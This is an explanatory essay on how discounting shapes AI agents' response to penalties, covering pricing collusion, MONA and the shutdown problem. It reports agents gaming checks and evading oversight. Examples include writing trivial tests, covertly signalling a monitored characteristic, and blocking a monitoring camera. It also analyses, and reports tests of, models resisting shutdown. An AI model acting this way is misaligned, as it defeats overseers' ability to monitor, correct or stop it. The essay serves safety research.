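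The researchers also matched each trained seller with an opponent that used a trigger strategy and began at the high price. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers undercut that price and set off a permanent price war. A seller that had learned to account for the threat would have kept to the high price. The researchers wrote two proper punishment rules into the table by hand and both worked as intended, so the table was large enough to hold such a rule.

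Finally, they paired sellers from different training runs. The average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn had seen the same collapse in a market with 20 prices, and attributed it to sellers learning how one particular rival behaved. Calvano and colleagues had also tried new pairings in 2020, but with learning still switched on. Profits fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. A new rival therefore disrupts high prices only temporarily if the sellers can keep learning.

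### Restraint that nobody has tested

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the sellers hold back because they never try the deviations that would be profitable. As random exploration fades, the sellers visit fewer pairs of prices, and their estimates for the other pairs stay close to their starting values or rest on a few trials. When exploration ends, the high prices become stable, and the sellers no longer gain the experience that could disrupt them. A finer price grid spreads the same amount of exploration over more situations, and the average on the price scale fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200.

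The delivery robot that has never been fined keeps crossing the playground because it hasn't learned about the penalty, whereas these sellers comply because they haven't learned how much a well-planned violation would earn. In both cases, an observer who sees only the usual behaviour can't tell what the agent would do if it had learned more.

The threat of a price war deters some violations but not all. It makes a simple undercut unprofitable in 92% of pairs, and a simple undercut is what an exploring seller is most likely to try. It doesn't deter a seller that can work out its best reply, but that requires complete knowledge of the rival's table, which no real seller would have.

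An agent that complies because the penalty exceeds every possible gain will keep complying after it explores further, but one that complies only because it has never found the profitable violation can stop after more training or better exploration, even if the penalty stays the same. To find out which kind of compliance a policy has, a developer can hold everything around the agent fixed and search for the most profitable violation, including plans that take several steps. Checking that one obvious violation loses money is not enough. Anyone who can query a frozen policy could run the same search, including on a language model that sets prices.

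### Sellers trained without a discount factor

Q-learning may be a poor guide to real markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most experiments use it even though there is no evidence that it is common in pricing software. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) cites work in which more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learning and did not collude.

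The discount factor is another weakness because its meaning depends on how long a period lasts. If sellers change their prices every hour, γ = 0.95 gives an effective horizon of 20 hours. A firm that discounts at 5% a year would have an hourly γ of about 0.999994. Frick calculates that even γ = 0.99 per half hour shrinks a profit one year away by a factor of about 10⁷⁷. Raising γ to around 0.999994 causes numerical trouble in Q-learning, and Frick argues that discounted profit isn't a well-defined objective when a neural network has to estimate values.

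Frick therefore trained sellers to maximise their average profit per period, with no discounting. Neither a single undercut nor a temporary price war changes an average over an endless future, so the algorithm compares prices by adding up how far later profits lie above or below that average. Each lost unit of profit then counts in full, however late it comes. The sellers used soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind SMBPO, and could charge any price within a range instead of picking from a list.

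In theory, such sellers are patient enough for any trigger strategy, but their results were mixed. After 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices, average profit over 100 runs was about 30% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, compared with about 40% for two sellers that chose prices at random.

Frick also repeated the forced one-period undercut, which was unprofitable in 36% of cases. He discounted profits at γ = 0.95 to compare the result with Q-learning, although the sellers had not trained with that objective. The undercut had been unprofitable in 41% of cases after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so there is little sign that deterrence grew as prices rose. When the undercut was profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent.

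The successful pairs look more like the original account of collusion. The rival punished an undercut for one period, and then both sellers raised their prices step by step. In one pair that Frick examined, prices recovered after a small deviation but fell to near the competitive level after a large one. Most of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs, by contrast, had only one set of prices to return to, whatever the deviation.

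Frick also checked longer undercuts. Of the deviations that were unprofitable for one period, 83% were still unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five. He did not calculate the best plan against each frozen rival, the test that the Q-learning sellers failed.

Pricing algorithms also earned high profits without punishing price cuts. Frick mentions that another common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, got more than 80% of the way to monopoly profit in about 5,000 periods. Sellers using it charged high prices whatever their rival did, so a rival could have undercut them in every period without starting a price war.

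## Training an agent to look only one step ahead

With γ = 0, the delivery robot ignores every later fine and crosses the playground in full view of the camera. With γ = 0.99, it may do something worse and turn the camera towards a wall to avoid the fines. Suppose turning the camera means giving up 2 units of reward now, but the next 30 crossings, worth 1 each, then bring no fines. Those crossings have a present value of about 26, so the robot turns the camera. With γ = 0, their present value is zero, so it leaves the camera alone.

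An agent must value future reward to prepare a violation over several steps, just as it must to be deterred by a delayed penalty. Some designers therefore want to set the discount factor γ to 0, or equivalently to train on single-step episodes. An overseer can penalise a plainly bad action immediately, but a plan made of harmless-looking actions is harder to catch. If training never credits an action with later reward, it gives the agent no incentive to give up reward now to set up a later exploit, for example by turning a camera or disabling an off switch.

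This only works if training with γ = 0 really does produce short-sighted behaviour, which turns out not to be automatic.

### A game against one's own past choices

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a very small test of this. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects, but here the other player is the agent itself one step earlier. Its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

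| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting gives it 0.5 more reward now than cooperating. But cooperating adds 1 to its next reward, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating therefore gives a higher discounted return when the discount factor γ is above 0.5. A short-sighted agent should always defect, so an agent passes this test only by defecting.

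Cooperation stands for any investment in higher future reward, including investments people wouldn't want the agent to make. The researchers' example is a news recommender that earns reward for predicting what readers will click. It can become more accurate by learning about its readers, or by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict. A recommender that considers only its next prediction gains nothing from driving readers away.

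A standard training algorithm with γ = 0 passed the test, and its agents almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way to tune an algorithm's settings. It trains many agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, and its score was only its reward on the last step of the interval. Yet with large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate.

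The selection step favours cooperators because an agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated at the previous step too. Suppose five agents all cooperate, earning 0 each, and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, so the algorithm replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it is now penalised for its own defection. One step later both defectors earn −0.5, the cooperators still earn 0, and the algorithm starts replacing defectors with copies of cooperators.

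This can happen even when the algorithm compares agents after every step. But when the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised total reward over each interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

Q-learning, the table-based algorithm from the pricing experiments, sometimes failed the test even with γ = 0 and no outer loop. In three of the first five runs, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time.

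This happens because the agent can't see its previous choice. If it could, it would always defect, since defecting earns −0.5 rather than −1 after a defection, and 0.5 rather than 0 after cooperation. But it keeps only one average reward for each action, and those averages depend on what it usually did just before. If both previous choices were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. An agent that repeats its last choice 90% of the time averages −0.4 from defecting and −0.1 from cooperating, so cooperation looks better.

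The pay-offs may also explain why the agent doesn't settle on one action. While it mostly cooperates, its few random defections earn 0.5, and its estimate of the value of defecting slowly rises until it switches. It then defects at almost every step and earns −0.5 each time, so the estimate falls quickly and the agent switches back. It therefore spends most of its time cooperating. The spontaneous coupling that can keep short-sighted sellers' prices high works in much the same way.

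How often this happens is less clear than the first five runs suggest. Over 30 runs, including those five, the agent mostly cooperated in 10. The researchers also had to start the agent with one invented memory of a defection that earned −0.5 and with cooperation as its previous choice. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. Once established, though, the cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000. The experiment shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect most short-sighted training to fail this way.

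### Swapping environments

The researchers' remedy, *context swapping*, separates each agent from the results of its own choices. They ran as many copies of the environment as there were agents and moved every agent to a different copy after each step. An agent that cooperates then raises the reward of the next agent in that copy, so it gets no advantage when the algorithm compares scores.

Swapping brought cooperation close to the level seen without an outer loop and made all the Q-learning runs pass. The weakest result came from groups of 10 agents compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

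Swapping did not work in a more realistic test, in which Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article made readers of that type more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw used the site more. With population-based training, recommenders became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also shifted faster and further. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused larger shifts than the others only when they were right more than 60% of the time. Swapping hardly changed the shifts, perhaps because the copies of the site had become too different from each other. A recommender moved to a site with different readers has to make different predictions, so swapping makes it harder to learn anything.

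Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best over whole tasks. This selection is also an outer loop, and it can favour far-sighted behaviour even if every update uses γ = 0.

### Approval as a substitute for foresight

An agent with γ = 0 is useless for most tasks that take planning, because early steps often earn no reward by themselves. *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, adds foresight through the reward.

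Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + γ·V(s′)

where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the value of the next state. With γ = 0 only r(s, a) is left. MONA maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is the overseer's *approval*, its judgement of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model. It may think as far ahead as it likes, but it has to judge the action without seeing what the action leads to.

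A one-step agent can be as capable as a far-sighted one if the approval it receives is good enough. If the approval A(s, a) equals the discounted value of the next state under the best policy, the MONA formula is identical to the ordinary one, and the agent acts optimally over the long run. If A reflects how well a human expert would do from the next state onwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. It can do better because it picks the action with the highest combined reward and approval, and doesn't have to copy the expert's choice.

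MONA is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single bad actions that earn high reward from *multi-step* reward hacking, where the high return requires at least two steps. Turning the camera and then crossing the playground is a multi-step hack. A patient agent learns it because V(s′) is higher once the camera faces the wall, but a MONA agent learns it only if the overseer approves of turning the camera.

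### What the agent still has reason to influence

The paper makes this argument precise with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with arrows from each action to the states and rewards it affects. By a known result, an agent has an incentive to control a variable in the graph exactly when arrows lead from its decision, through that variable, to a reward that counts towards the decision.

Under ordinary training, every later reward counts. An action changes the next state, which changes the one after it, and so on, so the agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count. By the theorem, the agent therefore has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval.

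Even when the theorem applies, the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. A robot that could make turning the camera look like routine cleaning would earn approval for it. But the robot has no incentive to use its current step to make the overseer easier to fool later.

The theorem also covers only what the training objective rewards, and a trained model can look ahead for other reasons. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model that acquired a goal elsewhere in its training might pursue a multi-step hack that MONA never encouraged.

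### Tests that an agent writes for itself

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks they designed to contain a multi-step hack. In the main comparison, both methods received the same feedback but differed in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the coding task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, and another language model rated whether each was valid and correct. It then wrote a program, which earned reward for the share of those tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test rating counted a tenth as much as the program's reward, and no rating measured whether the tests covered the whole problem. The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation.

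In ordinary training, the reward for the program also reinforces the tests the agent wrote, so the agent is rewarded for writing easy tests. After about 500 training steps, it was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. This program passed all ten tests and earned 0.016 more reward than a correct solution because it was eight characters shorter. Later in training, the agent's programs returned a constant.

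The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on separate tests it had not written. Each method had ten runs, and the paper plots this result as curves but gives no table of final scores. Both agents tried the hack during training. The MONA agent gained nothing from easy tests because the program's reward was not credited to the step in which it wrote them. It was not avoiding a penalty, since the model that rated the tests accepted trivial ones as correct.

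The set-up was somewhat artificial. Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers prompted it to be a bad programmer in order to leave room for improvement. They think this affected learning in subtle ways.

### Loan decisions and a monitored summary

The loan task also had two steps. The agent summarised an application without mentioning a certain personal characteristic, then accepted or rejected the application based only on its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the characteristic. The researchers built the data so that using the characteristic would still earn more reward.

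Both agents quickly learned to avoid the monitor's penalty. The agent with ordinary training still scored higher than any agent could without using the characteristic, because it had learned to convey the characteristic through the tone of the summary. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the characteristic in each application. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about the best possible for an agent that ignores the characteristic.

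The monitor penalised the mention immediately, so discounting did not cause this failure. The penalty covered one visible sign of the violation, and the later reward gave the agent a reason to commit the violation without showing that sign. An early penalty is therefore not enough if training still credits the agent's earlier actions with later reward from violations that the penalty misses.

### Blocking the camera

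The third task has longer episodes, of up to 50 steps. An agent on a four-by-four grid has to push one of two boxes into a hole. Each box that goes in adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole. The second box adds 1 and the extra steps subtract less than 0.5 in total, so a patient agent always gains from this hack if it has time to finish.

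Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the value of each state to an agent that pushes in one box as intended. They then varied the number of steps over which the trained agent maximised reward. With one step, the agent behaved as intended, but with more steps it learned to block the camera.

They also added random errors to the approval, to imitate a less competent overseer. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. With no approval at all, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it hacked less than with very inaccurate approval. When the hack required blocking the camera with more boxes, longer horizons were safe. Designers rarely know how many steps an undiscovered hack would take, though, so they usually can't use this result to choose a horizon.

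The researchers repeated the comparison with neural networks. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data they released:

| | Blocked the camera and hacked | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% |

Another test started with a network that always hacked. When trained with MONA, the network stopped hacking and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new network needed. MONA therefore does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

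These results are good evidence that the method works when the approval is accurate, but weaker evidence about how well it works on real tasks. The approval in the grid came from a perfect calculation of the intended behaviour, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps each.

The researchers also tried a task in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The agents with ordinary training tried several ways to coordinate, including signalling their limits through their opening bids, but never settled on one. They ended up bidding competitively, as the agents trained with MONA did, so the task couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

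### Penalties that the overseer has to foresee

MONA gives up the agent's own ability to learn from late penalties. Under ordinary training, the delivery robot follows the break-even rule and obeys if b < p·γⁿ·P. Under MONA neither γ nor the delay matters. If the overseer believes that a fine will follow with probability q, and subtracts the expected fine from its approval, the robot obeys if

b < q·P

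If breaking the rule gains 1 and the fine is 10, the robot obeys when the overseer puts the chance of a fine above 10%. A fine that arrives 5,000 steps later deters as well as an immediate one, so nobody has to raise it to offset discounting.

But the condition no longer depends on the true probability p. If half of all shortcuts lead to a fine and the overseer thinks that 5% do, the overseer's estimate gives the shortcut a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the robot takes it every time. More training doesn't correct this, because when the fine arrives, training subtracts it from the reward for whatever the robot is doing at that moment, and the shortcut keeps its positive score. If the overseer instead expects fines that never come, the robot will permanently avoid a harmless shortcut.

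So the agent takes a delayed penalty into account only if the overseer foresees it and immediately lowers the agent's reward to reflect it. The beam-firing agents in the berry experiment had the same role as the overseer.

### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer that can't predict an action's consequences well enough could wait to see them before approving the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model that was no longer being trained, let that copy make the decision, and used the reward for its decision as the approval. The agent still maximised a one-step reward.

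The exploit came back. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to make the decision that earned more reward, and changing the personal characteristic once again changed the decisions. This approval removed any reason for the agent to coordinate with its later self but gave it a reason to coordinate with the frozen copy.

The paper ranks ways of producing approval by how much they rely on outcomes, with the safest first:

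| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task itself | Rejects good plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Approves of mistakes that look useful |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee an exploit and count it as success |
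| Finishes the task itself and scores the result | The agent can steer the overseer towards an exploit |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any exploit that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real | Amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used predictions of how useful an action would be. In lower rows of the table, the overseer misses fewer late penalties, but the agent has more reason to exploit whatever determines the outcome. An overseer who wants the agent to heed unforeseen penalties therefore has to accept some of the incentive MONA was meant to remove.

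### Hacks that fit into one step

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the coding task, the agent could still write a program that recognises each expected test and returns the stored answer. Telling users what they want to hear is another example, since a single flattering reply can earn a high rating.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found this sort of hacking in a language model that wrote one reply at a time, each scored by a reward model. The score kept rising during training, but performance on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined. The model learned tricks such as packing several questions into one reply. Training on whole conversations produced similar trends and some of the same tricks, which means much of the problem did not depend on planning ahead.

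MONA's effect therefore depends heavily on what counts as a step. If the robot chooses a whole morning's route at once, turning the camera and crossing the playground are parts of one action, and MONA has no later reward to cut off. Farquhar and colleagues advise making the step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They expect that a very capable agent might need very short steps, but they don't know how short.

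A designer can also let the agent look a fixed number of steps ahead and add approval for the state it reaches. Unlike a lower γ, this gives rewards beyond the horizon no weight. The agent may still learn a hack that takes longer than the horizon if the preparatory steps happen to earn reward within it. A longer horizon does not always help. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a different path and gets −91.

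### The cost of MONA and attempts to learn approval

An agent trained with MONA learns only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. This excludes both harmful and brilliant plans that nobody understands. As an example of a brilliant plan, the researchers cite a move the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer judging moves in advance would probably not have approved it.

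For this reason, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose hacks developers could still mostly notice and correct. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people can't evaluate, or for cases where even rare hidden violations would be unacceptable.

Someone also has to supply approval for every step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that accurate step-by-step rewards take expertise and careful annotation, and that each added reward gives the agent something new to exploit. It also describes an alternative that still considers later rewards but values a plan by the lowest reward among its remaining steps instead of their sum. Three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have a value of 0.2, and adding high-scoring steps can't make up for the bad one. According to the survey, this change substantially reduced hacking of step-by-step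 rewards.

Heath tried to replace the perfect approval in the camera task with a learned one. One simple model estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack, and the difference between the two probabilities served as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

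That result is weak evidence about safety, as Heath acknowledges, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have taught the agent the task or brought back the hack. The 91.5% and 0% in the table above are not an independent replication, because Heath took them from the original team's files and did not retrain those networks.

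## Patience and the shutdown button

Training with γ = 0 gives an agent no reason to disable its off switch, but most useful agents have to look further ahead. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses decision theory to work out how such agents would treat an off switch.

The shutdown problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues described in 2015, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard. His agents have "beliefs" and "preferences" only in the sense that they act as if they had them.

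### Leave, prevent or cause

The agent has three options. If it leaves the button alone, it expects a press with probability g. It can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause one, which raises it to h. If P is the value the agent expects after a press and U is the value it expects without one, then leaving the button alone has expected value gP + (1−g)U, and trying to prevent a press has expected value fP + (1−f)U.

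By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers U to P will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers P to U will reliably try to cause it. Since f < g < h, preventing the press gives the best chance of U, and causing it gives the best chance of P.

The theorem needs six assumptions. Four are standard rules of consistent choice, such as preferring a higher chance of the better outcome. The fifth is that the agent thinks at least one step ahead. The sixth is that the agent is indifferent to tampering in itself, so it ranks two histories equally if they differ only in whether it tried to influence the button.

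This result does not apply to an agent with no preference between U and P, but the Second Theorem shows that such cases are rare. The theorem assumes that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, any option it prefers to X is also one it prefers to Y, so even the slightest improvement to one of them makes the agent prefer that one.

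Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its life can be short or long, it can find from 0 to 5 facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. This gives 36 pairs of one short and one long life. Each short life can tie with at most one long life, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 pairs. An agent that can tell good results from bad will therefore usually have a preference about the button too.

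### How much a patient agent will pay

In the First Theorem, tampering uses no resources. Real tampering takes time, energy or computing power, and the Third Theorem is about whether having to use them would deter an agent from tampering with the button.

Write the agent's life as a list of what it achieves at each step. Suppose it is patient enough to give up an amount e now for a gain of ke at the next step, and to refuse an extra e now if that would cost it le at the next step:

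⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ ≻ ⟨i, j⟩ ≻ ⟨i + e, j − le⟩

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". The theorem says that at least one of these must then hold:

- ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ ≻ ⟨i, shutdown⟩
- ⟨i, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨i + e, j − le⟩

The proof compares ⟨i, j⟩ with ⟨i, shutdown⟩. Because preferences are complete, one is at least as good as the other. If ⟨i, j⟩ is at least as good, the first line follows, and the agent gives up e to keep running. If ⟨i, shutdown⟩ is at least as good, the second line follows, and the agent gives up e to shut down. A more patient agent accepts a smaller k and l, so it gives up a larger e for the same later gain or loss.

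Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1. Thornley shows that it would also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

The theorem is slightly weaker than it may sound. In its first case, the agent gives up e for a future that includes the extra ke, so the proof doesn't show that it would give up e just to keep the future it already expected. How much it would give up for that depends on what that future is worth.

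With exponential discounting, the price is easy to calculate. Suppose preventing shutdown costs 5 units now and secures 1 unit per step from the next step on. The secured reward is worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.8 this is 4, so the agent leaves the button alone. At γ = 0.9 it is 9, so the agent gives up reward to interfere with the button. The agent's choice changes at γ = 5/6, or about 0.83, and at γ = 0.99 it would give up as much as 99 in reward.

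If tampering only lowers the probability of a press from g to f, it is worth (g − f)·γ/(1 − γ). Lowering this probability by ten percentage points is worth 0.9 at γ = 0.9 but 9.9 at γ = 0.99, so the more patient agent would give up 5 units of reward to tamper even though doing so would probably make no difference. If every future step instead brought −1, the same calculation would show how much reward the agent would give up to be shut down.

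### Why patience has the opposite effect here

A higher γ favours obeying the playground rule because it gives the later fine more weight. But it also favours tampering with the shutdown button. An agent that tampers gives up some reward now to keep all the later reward it would lose if it accepted shutdown, and a higher γ gives that later reward more weight.

Suppose the operator imposes a fine ten steps after either violation, and always detects it. The fine needed to deter the shortcut, which gains 1, falls as γ rises. The fine needed to deter tampering, which costs 5 and secures 1 per step, rises:

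| γ | Fine needed to deter the shortcut | Fine needed to deter tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.3 | None |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 11.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 104 |
| 0.999 | 1.01 | 1,004 |

A designer who raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 so that the robot gives fines more weight would have to make the fine for tampering nine times as large. That fine also has to be imposed on an agent that has just disabled the operator's main means of control.

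### Keeping the agent impatient or compensating it

Thornley finds the idea of training agents to be impatient promising, but points out that it makes them less useful. At γ = 0.8, the effective horizon is five steps. MONA partly avoids this problem because an overseer supplies the foresight. Even then, an impatient agent is safe only while tampering would lose it more reward than it is willing to give up. In the example, an agent with γ = 0.8 would start tampering if that loss fell from 5 to below 4, so the operator has to keep the loss above 4 in every situation the agent might meet.

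In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) mention heavy discounting as one reason an objective might encourage shutdown. They ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in testing will also accept it in a slightly different setting. They prove that if every policy within ε of the best return shuts down in fewer than N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best return does so in fewer than N + 1. The guarantee fails if the new setting lets the agent "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave.

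A designer could also compensate the agent for shutting down. In the example with γ = 0.9, any compensation with a present value between 4 and 9 works. Below 4, the agent gives up reward to prevent the press, and above 9, it does better by pressing the button itself. At γ = 0.99 the range is 94 to 99, so the designer has to estimate the value of the agent's future with a much smaller percentage error.

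Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction that adjusts automatically, so that shutting down and continuing always have the same expected value. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible and has no reason to keep the button working. They also discuss giving the agent a goal that expires after a set time, which limits what it can gain by staying on. At γ = 0.9, for example, giving up 5 units of reward to tamper is worthwhile only if at least eight steps remain. But they doubt that any time limit would be both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

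### What if people ask the agent to stop?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that Thornley's proofs, which he doesn't dispute, apply to the case that matters most for arguments about existential risk, where an agent is about to cause a catastrophe and people ask it to stop. Thornley's model includes a shutdown button but doesn't include such a request. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog with something disgusting in its mouth. The dog would rather eat it than drop it, but prefers to obey once told to drop it.

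Thorstad argues that a request changes the agent's choice in two ways. First, it gives the agent evidence that continuing could end badly. In the example with γ = 0.9, continuing is worth 9. Suppose the request convinces the agent that there is a 10% chance that continuing will instead lead to a disaster with a present value of −100. Continuing is then worth 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9, and the agent has no reason to give anything up to continue. Second, an agent that cares about human wishes isn't indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, so Thornley's sixth assumption fails.

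Both arguments require the agent to care about people to some degree, because the disaster changes its calculation only if it counts the disaster as a loss. Thornley, Roman and colleagues make this objection to *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an agent is uncertain about its goal and treats an attempt to shut it down as evidence about that goal. They say the method requires an agent that already aims at what its user wants, and that creating such an agent is the hard part. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) develops a related model, in which each of the human's options combines an ordinary choice with an instruction on whether to shut down.

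Thornley argues that an agent trained to avoid tampering with the button might learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training. It could still mislead its operators, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the button. Its aversion to tampering might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain. Patience makes both problems worse, because a patient agent will give up more to find a new method or to overcome its aversion.

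Thorstad replies that an agent can heed an urgent warning of catastrophe even if it falls well short of always doing what people want. That is reasonable for extreme cases, but operators also shut down agents that are working well, for example to replace them with a cheaper model. Such a shutdown request isn't evidence of a coming catastrophe, so whether the agent obeys depends on how much it cares about the operator's wishes.

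Thorstad also discusses tests of thirteen language models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Partway through a list of maths problems, the models learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, circumvented the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a later test by other researchers, explaining how to comply removed the resistance in three leading models. Clear instructions can greatly reduce resistance, but these tests don't measure how much a model would give up to keep running.

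An earlier theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) links shutdown directly to γ. It applies to a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation, where the agent can shut down or go to a state that it can revisit. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards for those two states makes shutdown no longer best when γ is high enough, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly. Adding more states that the agent can revisit gives more reward functions that favour staying on. If training is equally likely to produce any of these reward functions, including the original, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

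Thorstad rejects that last condition. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because the situation is new, and he argues that modern AI systems also generalise from experience. His criticism doesn't dispute the role of γ, but it removes the reason to think that avoiding shutdown is the likely result. It also bears on a conjecture by Alexander Turner and colleagues, quoted in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1. The conjecture is about optimal policies, which training may not produce.

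### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up complete preferences and train agents to have preferences only between *trajectories*, or possible lives, of the same length. Such an agent reliably chooses the better of two ten-step lives, but it chooses at random between a ten-step life and a twenty-step life, however much better one of them is.

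Thornley argues that this doesn't mean the agent would resist shutdown half the time, because real actions rarely determine when a shutdown will happen and usually only change the probabilities. He compares the agent to a customer whose flavour of free ice cream depends on the spin of a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel, and an agent with no preference among lengths of time before shutdown won't give anything up to make one more likely.

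His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer life more likely:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length, and allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both columns. For the same reason, it would never give up 5 units to prevent shutdown, whether γ is 0.8 or 0.999. A designer can still use γ to make the agent prefer finishing a task sooner, but a higher γ no longer makes it willing to give up reward to prevent shutdown.

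The argument applies only when resisting means giving up some reward. If the agent gave up nothing by disabling the button, it would have no preference either way and might disable it at random.

### Discounting repetition instead of time

Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train such agents. The agent plays a series of short runs in the same small grid, collecting coins. In run i, a coin of value c earns

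λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m

N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9.

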